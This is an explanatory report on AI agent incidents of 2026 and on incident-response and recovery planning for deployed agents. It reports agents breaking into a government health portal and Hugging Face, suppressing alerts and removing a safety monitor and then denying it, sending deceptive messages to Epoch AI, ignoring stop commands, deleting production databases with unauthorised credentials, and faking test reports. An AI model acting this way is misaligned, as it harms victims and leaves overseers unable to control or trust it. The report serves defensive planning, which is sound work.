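On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

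OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during the search for misaligned behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On either country's calendar, the email came 83 days after the access, 54 of them before OpenAI discovered the access and 29 afterwards. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay as 84 days because it counts from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the email.

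OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was necessary because the search covered billions of runs, but OpenAI could have named the portal early, said it was still investigating and sent the details later. It had told Hugging Face within a day of its first internal alert.

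The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed it to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later, according to documents released in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email, and the government announced it on 24 September.

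The government set up a taskforce to review the incident and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. It also asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

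The full extent of the agent's activity emerged later. In September, Marles described its contact with three other Australian websites as entirely normal. According to Information Age's timeline, published on 1 December, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to the Medicare portal.

### October's monitoring failures and the Epoch AI test

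On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed security alerts on 3 October, and one based on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor on 6 October. Both were doing internal coding tasks. The second agent later wrongly denied what it had done, so a company investigating an incident shouldn't rely on the agent's own account.

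OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder for agents to disable, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation for their behaviour. It disclosed the cases about two weeks after they happened, far sooner than in the Medicare case. But OpenAI didn't have to notify any outside organisation about these cases, and it didn't rate them among its most severe.

Also on 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The safety company Trajectory Labs was testing how agents behaved when given an impossible task and told never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents were based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch hasn't independently verified this.

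Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some falsely presented as coming from its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had placed on the site. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs found the problem by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website, but agents reached the real one again on 23 October. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests with internet access for the agents. Trajectory Labs suspended all testing on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have obtained Epoch's permission before the first test, and that it now recommends strict isolation for such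 tests, even those unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Response times compared

The table counts days from the first known access in each incident. The operator is the organisation running the agents. The Anthropic figures are for the earliest of its three original incidents, which happened on an unspecified day in April.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Days until the operator found it | Days until the operator told the victim | First containment step | Lasting change |
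|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 | 9 | Hugging Face closed the flaws, and OpenAI later stopped the tests | OpenAI monitors the reasoning of agents in similar tests and has stricter rules for stopping them |
| Anthropic evaluations | Anthropic | 85–114 | 88–117 | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations | Continuous checks of test transcripts and closer checks on suppliers |
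| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 54 | 83 | Services Australia began securing the portal | The government asked for the data to move to a safer platform |
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Up to 1 | 1 | The testers switched to a copy of the website | Trajectory Labs recommends fully isolated tests |

The victim itself noticed the attack only in the two fastest cases, but that doesn't prove that the victims' vigilance made the operators faster. The attack on Hugging Face was large, and agents were still active in OpenAI's network when OpenAI detected them, whereas the Medicare access was brief and left few traces.

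How long OpenAI took to notify Hugging Face also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's technical report mentions that agents in an unrelated project used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission on 26 May. If the count starts then, OpenAI took at least 55 days to tell Hugging Face that its agents had attacked the platform.

### Where the responses broke down

OpenAI and Anthropic had the records they needed to detect the attacks, but nobody examined them in time. Anthropic took about a day to find evidence that had been in its files, in some cases, for three months or more. Spot checks would probably not have found it sooner, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance, so software has to do most of the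 reading.

OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. The October cases also show that agents must not have access to the logs and monitors.

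Attribution was slow because Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know who was running the agents, while OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving but did not know whom they had attacked. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents only when they compared stolen credentials and Hugging Face reported finding the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Outsiders who lack the operator's records may never be able to tell whose agent was responsible. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentaram invadir sites de governos* (2026) reports that the research laboratory Transluce found failed attempts by agents to break into public websites in the United States and Canada, but couldn't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

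OpenAI's most damaging failure probably concerned who had the authority to stop work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were behaving similarly, but the people on call advised staff that they didn't need to stop the test.

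The test environment then failed on 4 July because of the agents' activity. OpenAI opened a security investigation, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The investigation's leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, so they approved the restart without fixing one of the main causes. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented this either, unless someone had linked the alert to the May observation before allowing a restart.

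OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so an agent could still continue for about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of secrets from a server and the first command that agents ran on a server. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt that attack, but a future one could move much faster.

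The rule will also stop some harmless work, because 30 minutes is often too short to understand what an agent has been doing. That seems acceptable for an internal test, which the company can run again, but interrupting a customer's agent halfway through a payment run could itself do damage.

Trajectory Labs had the authority to stop its tests but took 13 days to stop all of them, even though its agents returned to the real website after the first fix. It treated the first incident as a fault in the setup that it could repair while the work continued. After the second incident, it had good evidence that its controls didn't work.

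How well companies reached victims depended on whether they already knew whom to call. OpenAI and Hugging Face had a business relationship and were comparing evidence within hours. When Anthropic published its account, it still hadn't managed to reach one of the three organisations its models had attacked. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at a mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the email's subject was a "security vulnerability". Staff going through routine tips could easily have missed that an AI company's agent had already used the flaw.

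Telling the victim quickly matters most when it hasn't noticed the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of the attacks from its message, and Services Australia learned from OpenAI's. Until then, they had no reason to look for the weaknesses, which other attackers could also have found. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of an unfixed flaw in a government system for 29 days before it told Services Australia, the only organisation that could fix it.

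## What should a company's plan contain before an agent fails?

Several responses to agent failures in 2026 were slow because staff had to work out during the incident who could stop the agent or how to reach the people it had harmed. A company can settle such questions before it deploys an agent.

Much of the plan can come from ordinary computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025; SP 800-61 Revision 3) is NIST's general guidance. It recommends a written policy that defines an incident, assigns roles, explains how to rank incidents and names who may disconnect or shut down a system. This edition no longer gives detailed instructions for handling an incident, because the details change too often to keep current in a single document. A company has to look elsewhere for the parts of the plan that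 concern agents.

### What agents add to ordinary incident response

When an agent fails, the cause may be a sentence in an email or a note that the agent saved to its memory weeks earlier, rather than the software flaw, stolen password or malicious program that a security team usually looks for. If staff only restart the agent, it loads the same memory and may fail again.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, covers this case in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Software checks new memory entries for suspicious patterns. If it finds one, the team isolates the session, takes a snapshot of the memory and traces the queries that led to the entry before deleting or relabeling the harmful entries.

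Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the failure, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, investigators who rerun it 20 times have about a 36% chance of never seeing the failure. They would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. CoSAI therefore advises companies to keep the model's original outputs.

Investigators also can't rely on the agent's explanation, as OpenAI found when an agent denied removing a safety monitor. Staff can ask an agent for leads, but they should check its answers against records it can't edit. They should be just as cautious with AI tools that analyse the evidence, which CoSAI warns attackers can also target. An email that misled the office assistant might also mislead a model that summarises the assistant's logs.

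### What counts as an incident

Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US law, which describes an incident as an event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or violates a law or security policy. This covers an intruder, but it may not cover an assistant that uses a permission the firm gave it to delete the only copy of a project folder.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US national security agencies, defines an incident more broadly. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) counts any undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. In-Q-Tel had earlier examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. That share may not hold for today's agents, but a plan that covered only attacks would have missed nearly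 all of those incidents.

The plan also needs to define near misses. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write down, before release, why a system doesn't threaten national security, and then treat any event that weakens one of those claims as an incident. The engineering firm could do something similar. If it approved the office assistant partly because the assistant couldn't open the payroll folder, it would count finding out that the assistant can open the folder as an incident, even if the assistant has never done so.

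### Inventory and logs

Staff can't stop an agent they don't know about. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories of software and suppliers' services that update automatically, partly to find systems that employees use without approval. For each agent, the inventory should include:

- its owner and purpose
- the model and version
- its tools, permissions and credentials
- the data and memory it can read or change
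- the people and other systems that depend on it

Investigators also need to reconstruct what the agent did. CoSAI lists fields to log, including the time, the user's identity, the prompt, the output, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tool calls. A session identifier links these records. The list has no separate field for memory changes, although CoSAI's procedure for memory attacks depends on having a record of them. A deployer should add a field that records the old entry, the new entry and the text that led to the change.

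A firm with limited storage may delete logs before investigators need them. If it deletes logs after 30 days and a harmful memory entry goes unused for 60, investigators will find the entry but not the conversation that created it. Records of memory changes take up little space, so the firm could keep them longer than full transcripts.

Some warnings will come from outside a company's monitoring. CoSAI recounts that a researcher testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview learned from an unexpected email that the model had broken out of its container. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to give outsiders a way to report that a company's system is attacking them. Someone also has to read those reports promptly. Services Australia, for example, first saw OpenAI's warning about 36 hours after it arrived.

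### Severity levels and triggers

When several incidents need the same staff, Nelson and colleagues advise against handling them in order of arrival. They suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, how far an attack has progressed and how easily the company can recover. For an agent, it also matters whether the agent is still running and whether anyone can undo its actions. This ranking rates the damage to one company, whereas Anthropic's CJS scale rates the jailbreak itself.

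Each level needs triggers, observable events that lead to an agreed response. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for drastic ones. Staff learn to ignore alerts when too many are false alarms, and an automatic shutdown over a false alarm is expensive.

One of their invented cases shows how easily a threshold can go wrong. A model starts giving unrelated answers to about 15% of requests, rising to about 30% over the next hour. People see only a tenth of those answers, because software uses the rest. Access shuts down automatically for most users once people have marked 3% of responses as unsatisfactory.

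The plan has to specify whether the 3% limit is a share of all responses or only of those that people see. If it covers all responses, users can mark at most 1.5% at first, so the shutdown comes only when the fault has doubled. The limit is passed almost immediately if it covers only the responses people see. Triggers for agents should also depend on actions, such as the number of files deleted, because nobody may be reading the output.

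### Who may stop the agent

Nelson and colleagues note that senior managers may have the authority to shut down critical services. Waiting for their approval can take too long at night. In the same invented case, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep at 5 am, so the leader of the security team shuts the model down without further approval, as the team's written procedures allow.

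O'Brien and colleagues also describe the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to pause production. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and the legal department is consulted. A company that copies this arrangement should make clear that the model can be taken offline before the legal department is consulted.

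The case for giving junior staff this authority is partly arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage from waiting for approval, and *C* the cost of a mistaken stop. Stopping at once is cheaper on average when

*p* × *D* > *C*

If a mistaken stop costs €2,000 in lost work and a delay during a real incident costs €50,000, an employee should stop the agent whenever the alarm has more than a 4% chance of being real, so even someone who is 90% sure it is false should stop it. This threshold doesn't apply when a sudden stop is itself dangerous, as it could be for an agent that controls machinery, so the plan for such an agent needs a safer partial stop.

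Fewer people should have the authority to restart an agent, because a restart is unsafe if the person who approves it has missed the cause of the failure, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

### A containment plan written before release

Brennen says that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan covers what to do with the system until the cause is found.

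CoSAI suggests different measures for different system designs. If a system has memory, staff can isolate sessions and reset the memory. If it retrieves documents, they can quarantine the source, and if it uses tools, they can disable the tools or tighten the system's permissions. Nelson and colleagues say a company should also consider how long each measure is meant to last. For instance, the engineering firm could switch the office assistant off for the first few hours, then let it read and draft for up to two weeks without sending or deleting anything.

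The company should also decide in advance whether it would ever let an attack continue to study the attacker. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with lawyers first and warn that the attacker could use the delay to reach other systems. The risk seems especially high with agents because they act fast.

### Graded corrections by the developer

A deployer can stop its own agent, but a developer may have to protect all its customers from a fault in the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of "deployment corrections" so that the developer doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and full withdrawal. The table applies their advice to five of these:

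| Correction | Main cost | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain users, or admit only vetted ones | Honest users lose access if they resemble the attacker or aren't on the list | The developer has identified the attackers and can detect their return |
| Limit the number of requests | Long agent tasks slow down or stop | Better monitoring is in place |
| Remove a capability or tool | Products that rely on it stop working | Tests show that the fix works and causes no new faults |
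| Return users to an older model | Work takes longer or gets worse, and the older model may have the same fault | The newer model passes tests for the fault |
| Withdraw the model | Customers' products fail, and some customers move to competitors | Outside reviewers agree that the model is safe to release again |

A developer can combine these measures. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer limit the model to customers whose work is critical to safety. Everyone else would use the previous model until the developer had fixed the problem.

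A list of vetted customers helps only if their accounts are secure. In another invented case, a developer decides not to keep vetted customers connected because attackers could break into their accounts. The theft of a company's API key in 2026 showed that this is a realistic concern.

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as customers build products on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could depend on either. In some industries, withdrawing a widely used model could endanger lives. O'Brien and colleagues still want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and they accept that some models should never be restored.

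These corrections are largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

### What the developer and the deployer each do

CoSAI makes providers responsible for robust models, secure servers and standard safeguards. It leaves application filters, compliance monitoring and incident detection to the organisations that use the models. Assigning detection to deployers alone would be a mistake, though. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may notice an attack sooner because it can compare events across customers. A more practical division gives each company the tasks for which it has the information and access:

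| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Look for patterns across customers | Look for actions that make no sense for its own business |
| Containment | Block accounts, restrict the model or withdraw it | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials |
| Evidence | Keep conversations where the contract allows, and records of model changes | Keep tool logs, memory and copies of affected files |
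| Repair | Correct the model and its safeguards | Restore data and correct permissions |

The contract should settle where the provider's and customer's responsibilities overlap. Nelson and colleagues recommend stating which information a provider must share and whether it may act on the customer's behalf, for example by switching off a service. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to allow emergency restrictions and exceptions to promised availability, so that a developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. These terms protect the public, but the deployer must be able to survive the interruptions they allow.

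The deployer also needs a contact at the developer who can act outside office hours, and should have its account number and recent request identifiers ready. If the developer keeps no conversations under their contract, the deployer's logs may be the only record of what the model received.

### If the model disappears overnight

The model behind an agent can become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Nelson and colleagues recommend coordinating the incident response plan with the business continuity plan, which covers how the company keeps working during a disruption. Possible fallbacks include an older model, conventional software and people.

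Another model from the same developer may not be enough as a backup. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, but a developer might also withdraw older models until it has checked them for the same fault. A competitor's model avoids that problem, but it may need different prompts and tool settings, so the firm has to test it in advance.

Replacing an agent's model doesn't fix a problem that lies outside the model. If a harmful memory entry led the office assistant to leak files, a second model with the same memory and permissions might leak them too. Staff should start the replacement with a clean memory and read-only access.

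Manual work is the most independent fallback, if the firm has enough people. If the assistant processes 400 invoices a week and an employee can process ten an hour, the firm needs 40 extra hours of work a week. It could reduce that by paying only urgent invoices at first. O'Brien and colleagues caution that limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer in some areas than relying on a fallback.

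### Exercises, and how much is known about them

CoSAI recommends discussing a different simulated incident every quarter and practising technical tasks separately. In one of In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-plays, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences.

Such discussions can expose disagreements about who decides, but they don't test whether the stop button works. The engineering firm could put an email with a harmless hidden instruction in a test mailbox, let the assistant read it, and time how long staff take to notice the problem, stop the assistant and find the email. The firm should include the developer's emergency contact in at least one exercise.

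There is little good evidence on how many companies have tested such a plan. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared for AI failures but gives no figure. A review in Tech Policy Press (2024) found no clear, detailed plan for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It covered published documents, so the companies may have had better internal plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced more specific measures, such as OpenAI's rule for pausing work after its most severe alerts.

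It is also uncertain how much these plans reduce harm. Nelson and colleagues offer recommendations without measuring their effect, and O'Brien and colleagues illustrate theirs with invented incidents. The real incidents of 2026 suggest that clear authority to stop an agent and working contacts matter, but nobody can test how those incidents would have gone with a better plan. Companies could provide stronger evidence by publishing how long they took to stop an agent in exercises and in later incidents.

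### One page for the office assistant

The engineering firm could fit the essentials of its plan on one page. The entries and thresholds here are illustrative:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Office manager |
| Incident lead | IT manager, or the IT contractor on call outside office hours |
| Access | Can read the supplier mailbox, edit the project archive, run scripts without a network connection and email colleagues. Email to outsiders needs approval |
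| Who may stop it | Any employee |
| Who may restart it | The owner and the incident lead together |
| Records | Transcripts and tool calls for 90 days, and memory changes for a year, on a server the assistant can't reach |
| Fallback | A tested second model with read-only access, then two named employees |
| Outside contacts | The developer's emergency line, the firm's lawyer and its main clients |

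| Level | Triggers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1: minor | A mistake that staff can easily undo and that affects nobody outside the firm | The owner reviews it the same day and switches off the tool involved if necessary |
| 2: serious | More than 20 files deleted in an hour, three denied attempts to open a restricted folder in a day, or an unexplained memory change | Whoever notices stops the assistant and calls the incident lead |
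| 3: critical | Confidential data has left the firm, the assistant has entered another system without permission, or someone has altered its logs | Staff also stop every agent that shares its memory or credentials, and the lead calls the managing director and the lawyer |

| First hour | Action | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | Stop the assistant and write down the time and what happened | Whoever notices |
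| 5–20 minutes | Confirm that nothing is still running, cancel its credentials, and copy its memory, instructions and logs | Incident lead |
| 20–40 minutes | Use the tool logs to check which files and messages are affected, then set the level | Incident lead |
| 40–50 minutes | Call the developer and anyone outside the firm who may be in danger, and ask the lawyer about formal notices | Incident lead and managing director |
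| 50–60 minutes | Start the fallback and record what is known, what is uncertain and when to review the decision | Owner |

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containing an agent, but under this plan the company stops the assistant first, because an agent could send hundreds of messages while someone copies its files. Stopping it should destroy little evidence if the logs are on another server and nobody resets the memory before copying it.

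The final step is to separate facts from guesses, because early theories can be hard to give up. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an early proposal published for criticism, similarly prioritizes preserving evidence before one explanation becomes the official account.

The firm can check its thresholds against old logs. If the assistant made three denied attempts on each of two days in an ordinary month, a threshold of three a day would cause about 24 unnecessary stops a year. The owner might then raise the threshold, or correct the instruction that keeps sending the assistant to the wrong folder.

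Before restarting the assistant, the owner and the incident lead should know the cause or have removed the permission that allowed the harm. They should also repeat the failed task with test data. If the assistant had failed in 5% of runs, one run without a failure would mean very little, but 59 in a row would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Nelson and colleagues also recommend monitoring restored systems, since the next email may be worded differently from the one in the test.

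## How is a failing agent stopped, and its damage repaired?

Closing the chat window may not stop an agent, because much of its work happens elsewhere. Suppose the engineering firm's office assistant starts deleting files it should only sort, and an employee closes the window. The assistant may already have queued 300 more file changes, started a sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the job) on another folder, and scheduled a clean-up script for midnight. All of these can still run as long as the firm's servers accept the assistant's credentials.

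Telling an agent to stop may not work. *First Hours*, AI Investigations' playbook for AI incidents, describes an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails from an inbox despite repeated stop commands, until its operator killed the process on the machine. *When the agent has already acted*, an article by the law firm Bristows, recommends a control outside the agent that can pause it, cancel its credentials or make its access read-only.

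### The order of steps

The playbook advises using the gentlest measure that stops the harm, because harsher ones destroy more evidence. For the office assistant, the order would be:

1. Cut access. The incident lead cancels the assistant's keys and open sessions at the mail, file and payment services, and disconnects its machine from the network.
2. Stop the processes. The lead suspends the assistant, which freezes it with its working memory intact, and kills it only if nothing else works.
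3. Preserve the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
4. Find every affected system. Staff look for scheduled tasks, sub-agents, cloud jobs, new accounts and published code, and use the logs to list what the assistant changed.

Cancelling an agent's credentials and disconnecting its machine from the network is safer than doing either alone. A job already running in the cloud can continue after the machine is disconnected, and an agent that has found credentials missing from the firm's list can keep using them after the listed ones are cancelled.

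AI Investigations wrote the playbook from public accounts of incidents and says it has not yet been tested in practice. The steps are plausible, but nobody has measured how well they work.

### Stopping quickly without destroying evidence

Killing the process can erase the agent's context window, the text the model is currently working from, which may be the only record of what led to the failure. In the OpenClaw case, the main question is what the agent lost when it compacted its context (shortened older text to make room). The accepted explanation is the operator's own reconstruction.

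Bristows suggests designing the stop control to save the agent's state before stopping it. The engineering firm lets any employee stop the assistant, so its stop button should do this automatically. If saving the state takes more than a moment, the button should cancel the assistant's credentials first.

AI Investigations also suggests watching a harmful agent for 60 seconds if that is safe, because its behaviour is evidence. Waiting that long is only suitable when the activity is slow or harmless. In the PocketOS case described below, an agent destroyed a company's database in nine seconds.

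Once the agent is frozen, staff save the visible session and the process memory, then copy the agent's local files. They also ask the model's developer to keep its logs, which it may otherwise delete within 30 days. Next, they save records from email and other tools, then anything the agent published. For each copied file, staff record a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that can be used to detect later changes. They also note the exact model version, because developers can update models without telling users.

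The people involved should write down what they remember of the failure before they discuss it or read the agent's explanation. Staff should also copy everything before installing updates or tidying settings, since a repair can erase evidence of the cause.

### Which actions can staff undo?

The possible repair depends on what the agent did:

| Type of action | Example | Repair | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
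| Reversible | The assistant deletes a file that has a snapshot | Restore the file | The snapshot may expire |
| Compensable | It pays the wrong supplier | Ask for a refund | The supplier may refuse |
| Irreversible | It emails a confidential contract to a stranger | Warn the client and try to prevent further sharing | The stranger has already read it |

A reversible action can become irreversible while staff investigate. For example, email services often permanently erase deleted messages after about 30 days. Staff should therefore deal with any danger to people first, then with the repairs that have the closest deadlines.

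A firm can still make some irreversible actions harmless. If the assistant discloses a password, the firm can't take back the disclosure, but it can change the password before anyone uses it. It has no such remedy if the assistant discloses a client's trade secret.

Compensating for an agent's action requires knowing what happened. Suppose the assistant sends a payment and the bank's reply never arrives. Trying again could pay the supplier twice, while requesting a refund makes no sense if the payment never went through. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AID-Guard that holds the original authorisation while the outcome is unknown. It allows one replacement attempt only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect and can no longer take effect.

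### What recovery methods cost

Companies can prepare for repair in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Saves the state of data at one moment | Restoring it also removes good work done since |
| Versioned storage | Keeps past changes, so staff can return to any moment within a set period | Storage grows with the number of changes |
| Delayed commit | Holds the agent's changes or deletions before they become final | Work takes effect later, and someone may have to review it |
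| Compensating action | Offsets a completed action with another one | Fees, staff time and often a third party's cooperation |

A backup is useful only if it was made before the damage. The cloud provider Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days, according to its *Backups* documentation. If an agent corrupts some records and staff notice ten days later, every remaining daily backup contains the error. The newest clean weekly backup could be up to seven days older than the error, so restoring it could lose up to 17 days of work.

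Restoring only the damaged files avoids most of that loss. If the office assistant has damaged 40 files since morning while employees edited 300 others, the firm should restore only those 40. But it needs a reliable list of the damaged files, which is another reason to keep tool logs where the agent can't change them.

Delayed commits can prevent damage from reaching the original data. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a file system in which an agent's changes go into a separate layer while the original directory stays read-only. The firm could let the assistant reorganise a folder this way and have an employee approve the changes before they are committed. If colleagues have edited the originals in the meantime, the employee also has to reconcile the two versions.

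A delay before deletion needs no review, but it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. With a 48-hour delay, data that an agent deletes on Friday evening is permanently gone by Sunday evening, before most office staff return.

### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days experimenting with Replit, a platform on which people build software by instructing an AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted his live production database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. Lemkin also accused the agent of creating fake data and giving false reports about its tests, according to NDTV.

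The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to his post, reproduced by LatestLY, he tried one anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually.

The agent could have found the right answer in public documentation. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says it keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days, so Replit can restore a database to any point in that period. Lemkin suspected that the agent had invented its answer or didn't know about the available options. Someone who loses data should check with the storage provider and test the recovery tools before accepting that the data is gone.

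According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also removes later edits, database changes and the AI conversation context. A customer who rolls back immediately could therefore recover the data but lose part of the evidence, so they should export the conversation first.

Replit refunded Lemkin and promised to review what had happened. Fortune reports that the company also began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode. Separating the databases, a form of least privilege, is probably the most important change. A planning-only mode works only if software enforces the restriction.

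### PocketOS and Railway

The best-documented data loss caused by a deployed agent in 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and its cloud provider published its own account.

On 24 April, PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control of the company's Railway account.

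The volume held the production database and Railway's backups of it, so the command deleted both. PocketOS's latest separate backup was three months old. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though its own account can't establish the cause.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the old backup and helped its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A restored system can work normally and still not match outside records. At PocketOS, some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still charging them.

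Railway eventually recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the customer got all its data back. A deletion through the programming interface had previously taken effect immediately, while one through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that both now had the 48-hour delay.

Even the provider's staff can be too pessimistic about recovery. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that a deletion made through the same interface on 13 April was immediate and permanent. Less than a month later, Railway recovered PocketOS's data, which suggests that the other customer's data may also have been recoverable.

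Despite this recovery, Railway may not be able to reverse every kind of loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables inside a running database asked for the same help. Railway replied that the case was very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for such cases. A company should find out which kinds of deletion its provider's snapshots cover.

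### AIR: agents that repair their own incidents

Human responders may be too slow for many small incidents. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, February 2026) introduced a system that gives an agent rules for handling its own mistakes. Each rule specifies a tool that triggers it, an incident to check for, and how to contain and repair the damage.

One rule requires an agent that runs code to check after each run whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and ends the task. It then writes a guardrail, a new rule that blocks similar plans before the agent carries them out.

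Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on risky tasks for a coding agent, a simulated household agent and a browser agent. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| | Coding agent | Household agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that caused an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of 122 scored | 134 | 43 |
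| Incidents followed by an effective guardrail | 535 | 138 | 43 |

The coding agent's perfect repair score covers only about a fifth of its incidents. Xiao and colleagues left out categories they considered irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. AIR couldn't undo those incidents, though it could still learn from them.

Written repair instructions clearly helped. When the agents worked out repairs themselves, the success rate fell by about 11 percentage points for the household agent and 21 for the browser agent, and repairs took roughly 30% longer. AIR's browser score leaves out three undetected incidents, and counting them as failures reduces the 21-point difference to about 15.

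The guardrails also prevented most repeat incidents. Over three rounds, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. But each round used the same tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The researchers also wrote the original rules using the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks.

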